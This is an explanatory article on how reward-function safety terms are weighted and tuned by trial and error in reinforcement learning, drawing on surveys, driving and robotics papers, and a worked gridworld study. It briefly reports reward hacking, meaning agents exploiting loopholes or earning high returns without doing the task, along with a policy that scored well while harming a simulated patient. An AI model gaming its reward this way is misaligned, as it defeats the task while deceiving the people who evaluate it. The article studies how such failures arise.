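# How engineers set the safety terms in reward functions, and what the record shows

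## What is a safety term in a reward function, and what does tuning it mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions. The system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Engineers use it to make legged robots walk, steer simulated cars, play video games, and turn a raw language model into an assistant that answers questions. The reward function is the formula or model that produces the numbers. It usually adds several parts together, and a safety term is any part meant to discourage harm.

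For robots and cars, harm means injury to people, damage to property or damage to the machine itself, so penalties for hitting a pedestrian and for running a motor too hard are both safety terms. For language models, it means harmful or misleading text. In video games, where nobody gets hurt, a foul against another player, such as ramming a rival's car, is close enough to count.

Engineers have to decide how much weight to give each safety term relative to the other terms. The weight is often a single number in a settings file, and it affects how often the finished system hits things, strains its motors or writes something dangerous.

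### A delivery robot

Suppose a small robot carries parcels along a pavement. Ten times a second, its software reads the cameras and picks a speed and a direction. The policy is the learned rule that links what the robot observes to what it does. After every step, the reward function returns a number, which is positive if the robot got nearer to the customer's door and negative if it bumped into anything. One trip is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trip. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return.

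A reward function ranks behaviors by their total reward, so a crash can rank above staying parked even when it is correctly penalized. Knox, in a set of lecture slides titled *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a car that earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing on the fifth. That drive totals +3, while a car that never leaves its parking space totals 0.

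Most learning algorithms also shrink rewards that lie further in the future. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the standard definition of a discounted return, which for the robot reads

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At ten decisions a second, Knox calculates, a γ of 0.9 cuts a reward to a tenth of its value after about two seconds. With 0.99 that takes 23 seconds, and with 0.999 nearly four minutes. Suppose the robot turns into a crowded street and hits someone thirty seconds later. At the moment of turning, the penalty counts for about 5% of its face value if γ is 0.99, and about 74% if γ is 0.999. An engineer who picked γ to keep learning stable has therefore also changed how much a distant collision matters. Knox's advice is to leave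 discounting out of the definition of any task with a natural end, and to treat it purely as a setting of the algorithm.

The delivery company would judge the robot by a task metric, such as the share of parcels that arrive without anyone getting hurt, rather than by any of these numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that such metrics are often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A robot that starts out moving at random may never reach a door, so it never receives the 1 and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore replace the metric with a denser reward that gives some signal at every step.

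The reward used to evaluate a policy can also fail to rule out unsafe behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, describes a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

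### The weight as an exchange rate

Designers most often write the reward as a weighted sum. For the robot:

R = w₁·progress − w₂·collision − w₃·effort

Suppose progress is the number of metres gained towards the door, collision is the number of bumps, and effort is the battery charge used. The door is 100 metres away, so either of the two routes to it earns 100 metres of progress. Going through the market uses 10 units of charge and causes 0.2 bumps per trip on average. The canal path is a detour that uses 25 units and causes 0.05 bumps on average. If w₁ and w₃ are both 1 and we ignore discounting, the market scores 90 − 0.2·w₂ and the canal scores 75 − 0.05·w₂.

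| Collision weight w₂ | Market | Canal | Staying at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 72.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 65 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −310 | −25 | 0 |

The streets are the same in every row. Below a weight of 100 the best policy goes through the market, and above 100 it takes the canal. Above 1,500 the best policy is never to leave the depot, which hurts no one and delivers nothing. (The same arithmetic gives a reward function's indifference point, the probability of success at which a risky action and a safe default score equally.)

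With w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 100, one bump cancels out 100 metres of progress. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The designer may have chosen 100 because it is a round number or because the robot seemed to behave sensibly in the simulator, but any weighted sum sets a rate at which progress makes up for harm. A designer who would rather not choose that rate can instead set a maximum for expected harm, called a cost limit.

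Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this leaves the wrong people to decide the trade-offs. Their example is a reservoir that has to produce power, irrigate fields and avoid floods. An engineer who sets the flood penalty has to assume what the government would prefer and guess how the penalty will affect the trained behaviour. That effect is hard to guess because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. For the robot, raising w₂ from 90 to 110 cuts bumps by three quarters, but raising it from 110 to 1,400 has no effect.

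A single total also makes a decision hard to question afterwards. Hayes and colleagues point out that if a household robot smashes a vase, its owner can learn from the total only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. If the designers had kept the objectives separate, the owner could learn that swerving would have added half a percentage point to the chance of hitting the family dog, and could then disagree with either the estimate or the priority.

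A larger safety penalty does not reliably make a controller safer, even in a task where safety is the main goal. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a controller for a car that has to avoid an obstacle while recovering from a skid. With weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for an auxiliary stabilising term, the paper reports success in 81.8% of trials. Raising only the safety weight, to 1.2, lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution in the middle of the manoeuvre. Halving the progress weight also lowered it. Each policy got only 100 test runs in one road scenario, and chance alone shifts such a rate by about four points, so small differences between policies are weak evidence.

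Part of the difficulty is that there is no natural way to convert between metres, bumps and battery charge. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suspect that this is one reason researchers resort to trial and error. They raise the possibility of expressing everything in money. There is a precedent for this: in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million for decisions that trade costs against small risks of death.

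### Reading a published reward

The exchange rate between reward terms in a real system can differ a good deal from the one its weights suggest. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), a paper on training navigation robots, uses a reward similar to the one in the delivery example: +2,000 for reaching the goal, −200 for a collision, −10 for leaving the walkable area, and some much smaller terms. Colliding or leaving the walkable area also ends the episode, so the robot can no longer earn the 2,000. Ignoring discounting and the small terms, a robot that would otherwise certainly have reached the goal loses 2,200 by colliding and 2,010 by leaving the walkable area. The collision is therefore less than 10% worse, even though its penalty is twenty times as large.

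*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead lets an episode continue after a collision. Its simulated robot arm has to reach a target among pillars and can pass straight through them. Each step inside a pillar incurs a penalty with weight 0.2, compared with a weight of 1.0 for progress, so the total penalty for a collision depends on how long it lasts. Episodes continue because, in early runs where a collision ended the episode, the version without the paper's extra safety guidance ended up colliding 100% of the time. A constant penalty per step also discourages long detours, which creates a tradeoff between path length and safety.

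Designers also choose what counts as a collision. In *X-NavDP* (2026), another navigation system, the penalty applies only when contact force exceeds 6.5 newtons (roughly the weight of a 660-gram object) or jumps by more than 2 newtons. A designer could make that robot more careful by lowering these thresholds, without changing the penalty's weight in the reward function.

### Outcomes and hints

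The −200 penalty for a collision in *From Seeing to Experiencing* measures an outcome that the designers presumably care about for its own sake. The same reward function has a second collision term, a tiny penalty that grows as the robot gets close to an obstacle. This second term is reward shaping, a hint about how to do the task that designers usually add to speed up learning. One way to tell the two kinds of term apart is to ask whether anyone would mind the penalized event if everything else turned out well. The second term is shaping because nobody would mind a robot passing close to a lamp post without touching it.

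The distinction matters because giving up a real outcome to satisfy a hint is a loss, while giving up some of one real outcome for more of another can be an improvement if the reward weighs them correctly. Knox and colleagues cite a driving reward that penalises changing lanes. This hint is reasonable most of the time, but it also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Their rule is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", with exceptions only for good reason.

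Some hints are harmless by design. Suppose the delivery robot earned +1 for every step towards the door and 0 for every step away. It could collect reward forever by pacing back and forth. A penalty of 1 for every step away would cancel the reward from pacing. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, generalises this idea. The designer gives every situation a score and bases the hints only on changes in that score, with a correction for discounting. Under the method's assumptions, the best policy is then the same with or without the hints. Researchers call such shaping "safe", meaning safe for learning rather than for people or property.

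Outcomes can be hard to tell from hints when no task metric has been agreed. Keeping a metre away from pedestrians might be a hint for avoiding collisions, or an outcome in its own right if passing closer frightens people. A motor-effort penalty might stand for wear on the machine, or it might only be there to make the movement smoother. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that their own sorting of driving rewards was subjective. They were confident that 13 of 19 publications used shaping and thought two more were arguable. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied most closely came with an explicit statement of which terms were hints. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a small weight means that the designers gave little importance to a harm or that they wanted to nudge the learning algorithm modestly.

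### When a learned model supplies the score

No one has a formula for a good answer to a question, so developers of language models use preference training. A person, or another AI system, compares two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

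If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that judges will pick A about 73% of the time. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. The gap reflects how reliably judges prefer one answer, not how much is at stake. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of instructions for poisoning a neighbour, so the two gaps could be about equal.

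The reward model replaces the formula, but developers still need weights to combine more than one signal. For example, one reward model might score helpfulness and another harmlessness. A detailed but risky answer gets 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a polite refusal gets 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the risky answer wins by 2 to 1.5. Doubling the weight on harmlessness makes the refusal win by 2.5 to 1. Developers also commonly add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier version and needs its own weight.

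*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes the weighted sum as perhaps the simplest way to combine such signals, with the drawback that someone has to supply explicit weights. It started by estimating the weights statistically from a set of human preferences. One alternative is to count only the lowest score, but identifying the lowest assumes that the scores share a scale.

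### Tuning by trial and error

Trial-and-error reward design is a loop:

1. Write a reward function, typically a weighted sum with guessed weights.
2. Train a policy on it with some learning algorithm.
3. Watch how the policy behaves, or measure it against a task metric.
4. Change the weights or the terms, and go back to step 2 until the behaviour is satisfactory.

In the delivery example, an engineer starts with w₂ at 50 and sees the robot barging through the market. The engineer raises the weight to 200, retrains, sees the robot take the canal, and stops. The engineer has learned that 200 gives acceptable behaviour with this algorithm, on this map, after this much training, but has not considered whether a bump is worth 200 metres of progress.

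*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the formal version of what the loop is looking for:

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))]

A(R) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces when trained on reward R, and F is the designer's measure of how good that policy is. The goal is to find the reward that makes F highest on average. Because F depends on the policy that A produces, a different algorithm may have a different best reward, so a reward can be overfitted to the set-up that produced it.

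Knox and colleagues accept the loop in two situations. A designer may tune shaping terms this way if they are kept separate from the real reward, since these hints are part of the solution and don't change the problem. A designer may also revise the real reward after seeing a policy do something that changes their view of the task, such as making the robot frighten people without touching them. Knox and colleagues object to redefining the task just because the current algorithm struggles with it.

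People no longer have to run the loop themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The system kept the best reward and prompted the model to revise it. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, and the paper suggests this was probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients.

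## How often are reward terms set by trial and error?

The rate of trial-and-error design was close to 100% in two published counts. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers behind eight driving papers, all of whom had tuned their rewards by hand. Both counts cover whole reward functions, and no study has come to light on how designers chose the safety terms in particular.

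### A survey of 24 practitioners

Booth and colleagues invited people from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities, and offered a raffle for a $15 gift card. Only people who had designed a reward function in the past year could continue. Of the 24 who finished, 12 had most recently worked on a robotics task and eight on a gridworld (a toy problem on a grid of squares). Most of the others had worked on games or on tasks with several agents, and none of the 24 named a language model.

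Twenty-two people answered yes and two answered no to the question "Did you use trial-and-error to refine your reward function?" In the paper's main text, this becomes 92% who used trial and error to *design* their most recent reward function, a slightly stronger claim than the question supports. Someone could truthfully answer yes whether they reasoned carefully about every weight and then adjusted one after a disappointing run, or guessed all the numbers and tried fifty versions.

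Fifteen of the 24 respondents had started from a reward function that someone else had written, for instance in a publication. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 15 mentioned intuition about how the agent would learn. Copying matters for safety terms because a collision penalty can pass from one project to the next without anyone tuning or justifying it. If the new designer adjusts only the progress term, the project still counts as trial and error.

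Thirteen people changed the reward because the agent's performance had levelled off too low, and seven changed it to close a loophole the agent was exploiting. Changing the reward to get past a plateau can be either a harmless hint or the kind of redefinition Knox and colleagues object to, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

Most commonly, people judged a reward by watching the agent after training (18 people) or plotting a performance metric (15). Watching is a good way to catch frequent failures, such as a robot that falls over every time, but a poor way to catch rare harms. If a delivery robot hits someone once in 1,000 trips, an engineer who watches 20 trips has about a 2% chance of seeing it happen.

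The 92% figure comes from 24 people. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 99%. But they were volunteers, and the appendix doesn't give the number of people invited or the split between companies and universities. The answers are also self-reports. Booth and colleagues partly made up for this by watching 30 experts design a reward, but only for a toy task. The survey is good evidence that trial and error is common in research groups like the respondents'. It is much weaker evidence of whether the true rate is nearer 75% or 95%, and it provides almost no evidence about teams that build products.

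### Eight replies from driving researchers

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily picked 10 for close study and wrote to the authors. For eight of the papers, the authors described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight accounts were roughly the same. The authors had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or revised the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

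Booth and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as covering "all of the surveyed publications". It covers eight of the 19, and the accounts came from correspondence rather than from the publications. Even if the eight were a random sample, eight out of eight would be compatible with a true rate as low as 63%. However, Knox and colleagues selected the papers before asking about the process, rather than seeking volunteers for a survey about reward design, so enthusiasm for the subject is less likely to have skewed the result.

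The appendix lists the rewards from the eight driving papers, and in seven of them a collision triggers a penalty, either directly or by ending the episode. The eighth rewards driving at the desired speed, penalises changing lanes, and has no collision term. So seven teams hand-tuned a reward that contained a safety term, but their accounts do not establish that they adjusted the collision weight.

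### Later work and industrial teams

Claims that trial and error is the norm are much more common than data on it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, describes reward design as traditionally manual and iterative, citing Knox, Booth and Hayes. Muslimani and colleagues write that most practitioners rely on trial and error, citing Booth. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also cites Booth in describing the process as laborious and error-prone even for experts. The data behind all these claims come from only the 24 practitioners and the eight driving papers.

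Reviews of particular fields describe trial and error but don't measure how often engineers use it. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes manual reward shaping as an engineer defining each component and tuning each weight. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, finds that the categories in reward functions are often inadequately formulated and lack standardisation. It proposes a framework for validating rewards.

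The best available evidence on industrial teams comes from game development. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create computer-controlled characters: seven at large studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. They used snowball sampling, in which participants refer others. The six lab employees were the ones using machine learning, and their employers expected proofs of concept rather than finished products.

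One of the six, a designer, described setting a goal for the agent's behaviour, running a training session, evaluating the result and tweaking parameters for the next one. Each round took days. This is trial and error, but the "parameters" may not have been reward weights, and the interviews covered challenges at work in general. The same designer had seen reward hacking, where an agent earned suspiciously high returns without completing its task.

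Developers at the commercial studios, who mostly wrote their characters' behaviour by hand, had a similar complaint. They broadly agreed that tuning many numeric parameters was tedious and opaque. A team that gave up learned policies would therefore not necessarily escape hand-tuning.

We found no survey of teams that sell trained robots, put self-driving cars on the road or release chatbots. Any new survey would also need to ask whether a person or a language model does the tuning, since language models can now run the trial-and-error process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods for designing rewards iteratively, and many of them use a language model this way. An engineer who uses one of these automated methods might report no hand-tuning, even though the reward still came from trial and error.

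### Data on a single safety term

The closest data on a single safety term come from a laboratory study. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set eight reward weights, including one for crashing, for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Participants watched pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing attempt, then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After each change they saw how their reward scored the clips, but they did not train an agent, so each round took less time and computation than usual.

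The crash weights ranged from −1,000 to +20. Since only ratios between weights matter, it is more informative to compare each person's crash penalty with their own reward for landing safely:

- Five people made the two equal, so that one crash cancelled one safe landing.
- Four made the crash penalty smaller, at between 0.5% and 32% of the landing reward.
- One gave crashing a weight of zero.
- One gave it a positive weight, which rewards crashing.

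All 11 people worked from the same task description and the same expert's preferences. The expert cared most about landing on the pad, but among failed attempts sometimes preferred a quick crash to hovering and wasting fuel, so a small crash penalty was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the size of the crash penalty relative to the reward for success depended heavily on who set it. Each person made between 5 and 89 adjustments, so someone who reports using trial and error may have made a few adjustments or dozens.

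*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), an earlier experiment on the same alignment metric, also had 11 practitioners. They chose between ready-made reward functions, some from data that Booth and colleagues had released, so the experiment adds no new count of how people design reward functions on their own.

### Why published papers understate the practice

Knox and colleagues learned about the tuning in the eight driving papers by asking. A paper normally presents only the final reward. If an engineer tries 20 collision penalties and keeps the last, the reader doesn't see the other 19 or any failures they caused. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, and suggest that designers may have noticed such loopholes during tuning and removed them.

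They suspect that when a paper presents a reward without describing how it was designed, its authors probably used trial and error. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't be turned into a count, because some of those authors may have used another method. Counting only the papers that openly describe trial and error would give too low a number.

Papers often omit even the facts needed to interpret the final reward. Of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. For the other nine, they had to ask the authors for missing details, which the authors did not always have. The CARLA paper, which introduced a widely used driving simulator, was one example, and its first author only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99. Another paper's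 first author did not know how much simulated time one step represented.

These details change how much a safety penalty counts. Time steps in the 10 papers ranged from 33 milliseconds to two seconds. The delivery robot took ten steps a second, so a discount factor of 0.99 reduced a penalty thirty seconds away to about 5% of its full value. With two-second steps, the same penalty would keep about 86%. A reader who knows only the collision weight could therefore misjudge its influence by a factor of 17.

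Even a full specification of a reward function would not show how its numbers were chosen. The one paper with a fully specified reward function, by Liang and colleagues, is not among the eight whose authors described their design process. Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers publish both the full specification and their reasons for choosing it.

### What recent papers disclose about their weights

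Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary a good deal in how much they explain about how reward terms were set. The examples here illustrate the range, but there are far too few to show how common each level of detail is.

Some papers list their reward weights without explaining how they were chosen. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, trained a policy that adjusts how far ahead a racing car's steering controller looks and how sharply it turns, and tested it on a real one-tenth-scale car. Their table lists 11 reward weights, including 10 for a collision and 1.8 for speed, but gives no reason for any of the values. They did report how they chose some other settings, using an automated search tool for the learning rate and a short sweep for the fixed steering gain of a comparison controller.

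Without a stated reason, the collision weight is hard to interpret. If speed enters the reward in metres per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s earns 18 points from the speed term in a single step, more than the 10 it loses by crashing. A collision could still greatly reduce the total reward if it ends the episode. Readers can't tell from the table whether 10 reflects a judgement about collisions, a value that happened to work, or a number carried over from earlier code. Two of the 11 weights are zero, and these may be left over from earlier versions.

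Other papers explain what each term is for. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, prints a purpose beside each weight in its reward table. For example, a penalty on rolling and pitching has a weight of 0.001 and is meant to stabilise the robot's base and reduce wobbling. These descriptions help a reader tell outcomes from hints, though they don't explain why the weight is 0.001 rather than 0.01. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) gives a reason for changing weights over time. Its regularisation terms, which restrain the robot's movements, start at zero and rise over the first 10,000 training steps so that the policy converges faster. This explains the schedule but not the final values.

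The most informative papers report results for several values of a reward term. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares six reward configurations for a language model that writes process models (formal descriptions of workflows). A valid output scores between 0 and 1, and an invalid one scores either −1 or 0, depending on the configuration. Two of the six are mathematically identical, and the researchers ran both to check whether separate implementations would produce different results. Few reward comparisons include this control, and without it, readers can easily mistake a difference caused by the code for an effect of the weight.

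*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested reward weights for a simulated human arm. When the reward had no effort term, varying the weight on distance to the target across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. With an effort term, the balance between the weights mattered, and too large an effort weight made the arm fail its task. The paper concludes that designers don't need to find one exact set of weights, although they may still need a few rounds of adjustment.

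This result covers distance and effort, and may not hold for safety terms. The skidding car described earlier is a partial counterexample, because it did worse with a larger safety weight. If the result did hold, tuning safety terms by hand would be less worrying, since many different guesses would lead to similar behaviour. Even within one system, some changes to a weight can make little difference while others change the behaviour sharply, as with the delivery robot. If an engineer reported its collision weight as 1,400 without a sweep, readers would not know that a slightly higher value would keep the robot at the depot.

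## What happens when experts tune a reward by hand?

Booth and colleagues ran the survey in which 92% of practitioners reported using trial and error, and they tested what hand-tuning produces. They trained agents on thousands of reward functions and found that rewards that did well with one learning algorithm and settings were barely more likely than the others to do well when the algorithm or settings changed. They also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for the same small task, and 16 of them submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts.

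### A task with four reward numbers

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with some walls. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. On each of its 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It counts as hungry on every step except the one right after it eats. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

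The task metric, M, is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until thirst returns, and walks back.

The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

Written this way, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can choose different numbers to speed up learning, for instance by raising the second to encourage drinking. Nothing in this world can get hurt, so the closest thing to a safety term is a negative first number, which penalises a bad state that the agent has to risk to do anything useful.

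### When a good reward stops working

Designers usually test their rewards with one algorithm and one group of settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit to those conditions, D₁, if there is another reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

E[M | r, D] is the average task metric of policies trained on reward r under conditions D, which include the algorithm, its settings and the environment. D without a subscript is the full range of conditions in which someone might use the reward. Reward r₁ is overfit if it beats r₂ under the conditions the designer tested but loses to r₂ on average across the full range. Overfitting is less of a risk for a team that will only use one algorithm on one robot, and so has a narrow D, than for a team that publishes its reward for others to copy.

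To see how much the conditions matter, Booth and colleagues built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped some that obviously favoured drinking over eating and kept 5,196. They trained an agent ten times on each reward using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. They repeated this with different discount factors and different learning rates, which set how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. In a second experiment, they used 107 rewards written by the human participants to compare Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

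Each reward's score was the total number of steps during training when the agent was not hungry. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Conditions compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
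| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has about a 53.5% chance of also beating it at 0.8, little better than a coin toss. Even with the correlation of 0.25 between PPO and A2C, a reward that wins under one algorithm has only about a 62.5% chance of winning under the other.

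One reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], worked with DDQN but failed with A2C. Over 5,000 episodes it scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 non-hungry steps per episode, but only 107 with A2C, so the A2C agent almost never ate. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the gap was so large, and extreme results tend to shrink when repeated. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 28 non-hungry steps per episode for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

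Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. Ten training runs per reward is not many, and Booth and colleagues don't report how well two rankings agree when only the random seed changes. Retests in their appendix hint at such noise, because they show that the ranking at a discount factor of 0.8 put the wrong reward first. That reward averaged about 44 non-hungry steps per episode over 1,000 retests, while the winner at 0.99 averaged about 54 under the same conditions.

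The best reward in that retest was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and shifted down by 0.05. Knox points out that such changes don't affect which policy is best when every episode has the same length, as here. The plain metric was also the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. At the higher learning rate, though, the rescaled version did much worse than a shaped reward. Still, a reward close to what the designer wanted performed better than the low correlations might suggest.

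The scores also cover all of training, so a reward can rank low because the agent learned slowly, even if it learned the right thing in the end. For a safety term, the finished policy's behavior is usually what matters, and the human study tested that more directly.

### Thirty people, one hour each

The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could while thinking aloud. The software plotted the task metric separately from the participant's own reward and showed where on the grid the agent spent its time. Everyone received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10.

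Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, and only two kept their first. Twenty-nine of the 30 used reward shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward described the task correctly. They used value iteration, a planning method that works from the rules of the grid, to compute the best policy under that reward, and compared it with the best policy under the task metric. A failure on this test therefore comes from the reward or the chosen discount factor, not from an unlucky training run.

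With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 people (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in some layouts. Eight of the 12 rewards designed on a 6×6 grid failed, as did eight of the 18 from later participants, who used a 4×4 grid. The software drew a new layout for every agent and put food and water in opposite corners a third of the time, so someone who trained four agents had a 20% chance of never seeing such a layout.

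To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice passed in the easy layouts, and retrained each person's rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C at fixed settings. They counted a person as having overfitted if any reward they had abandoned beat their final one by more than 20,000 non-hungry steps (four per episode) under any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) met this definition. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 non-hungry steps per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

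This is a loose definition of overfitting, because an abandoned reward has to outperform the chosen one with only one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

### The agent that never eats

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by rating how good it is to be in each state. Participant P25 gave 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1.0 to being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

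A rough calculation shows why. On the 4×4 grid, the food can be as far as nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns:

| | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, only hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
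| **Whole trip** | **28** | | **3.7** |
| **Stay at the water instead** | **28** | **0.3** | **8.4** |

This leaves out discounting and the single step on which the agent is thirsty but not yet hungry. The agent earns more than twice as much by staying at the water, even though this trip is a lucky one, with only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. Under the task metric, the agent would earn 10 for the same trip and nothing for staying at the water.

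If the food is three steps away, the round trip earns 7.9 and staying earns 4.8, so the agent should go and eat. A designer who saw only short distances could reasonably conclude that the reward worked. A larger penalty for being hungry and thirsty would not help at longer distances, because the agent already avoids that state by never leaving the water. The delivery robot stayed at its depot for much the same reason.

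P25's mistake was to rate each state on its own. A learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so staying indefinitely in a state with a small positive reward can earn more than reaching a much better state that takes effort to get to. Booth and colleagues identify this mistake as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation, and noticing it didn't guarantee a good result. P23 warned that with a positive reward for being only hungry, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23 then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for being only hungry and fails when food and water are in opposite corners. By the same rough calculation, a lucky nine-step trip would earn 14.05 and staying would earn 14, but many trips are unlucky, so staying earns more on average.

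Knox and Stone had earlier found that people without training in the field make the same mistake when they give feedback to a learning agent. Knox wonders whether the word "reward" is partly to blame, since it suggests praise for being in a good state. One remedy is to choose rewards whose total has a clear meaning. For example, a reward of −1 per step until the goal adds up to the negative of the time taken, so the designer can ask directly whether they want a shorter time.

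### Is this just normal engineering?

Engineers could object that they build almost anything by repeated testing and revision. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) describes reward design as iterative across optimal control, including in methods that plan with an explicit model instead of learning by trial. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster learning algorithm for humanoid robots, partly because robot rewards often need several rounds of shaping and retraining. On this view, the sensible response is to make each round faster.

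The transcripts partly support this defence. Half of Booth's participants debugged as one would hope an engineer would, naming a specific error before changing their reward. P5, for example, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent for walking back to the water. Others were closer to guessing. When choosing one of the four numbers, P28 said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

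The participants also had good reasons for some of the choices that count against them. They knew that the research team would train their final agent with the algorithm and settings they submitted, so the bonus encouraged them to tailor the reward to that algorithm. The overfitting measure does not take their chosen algorithm into account. The bonus also depended on performance accumulated during training, so shaping that sped up learning could raise the bonus even though it wasn't strictly necessary.

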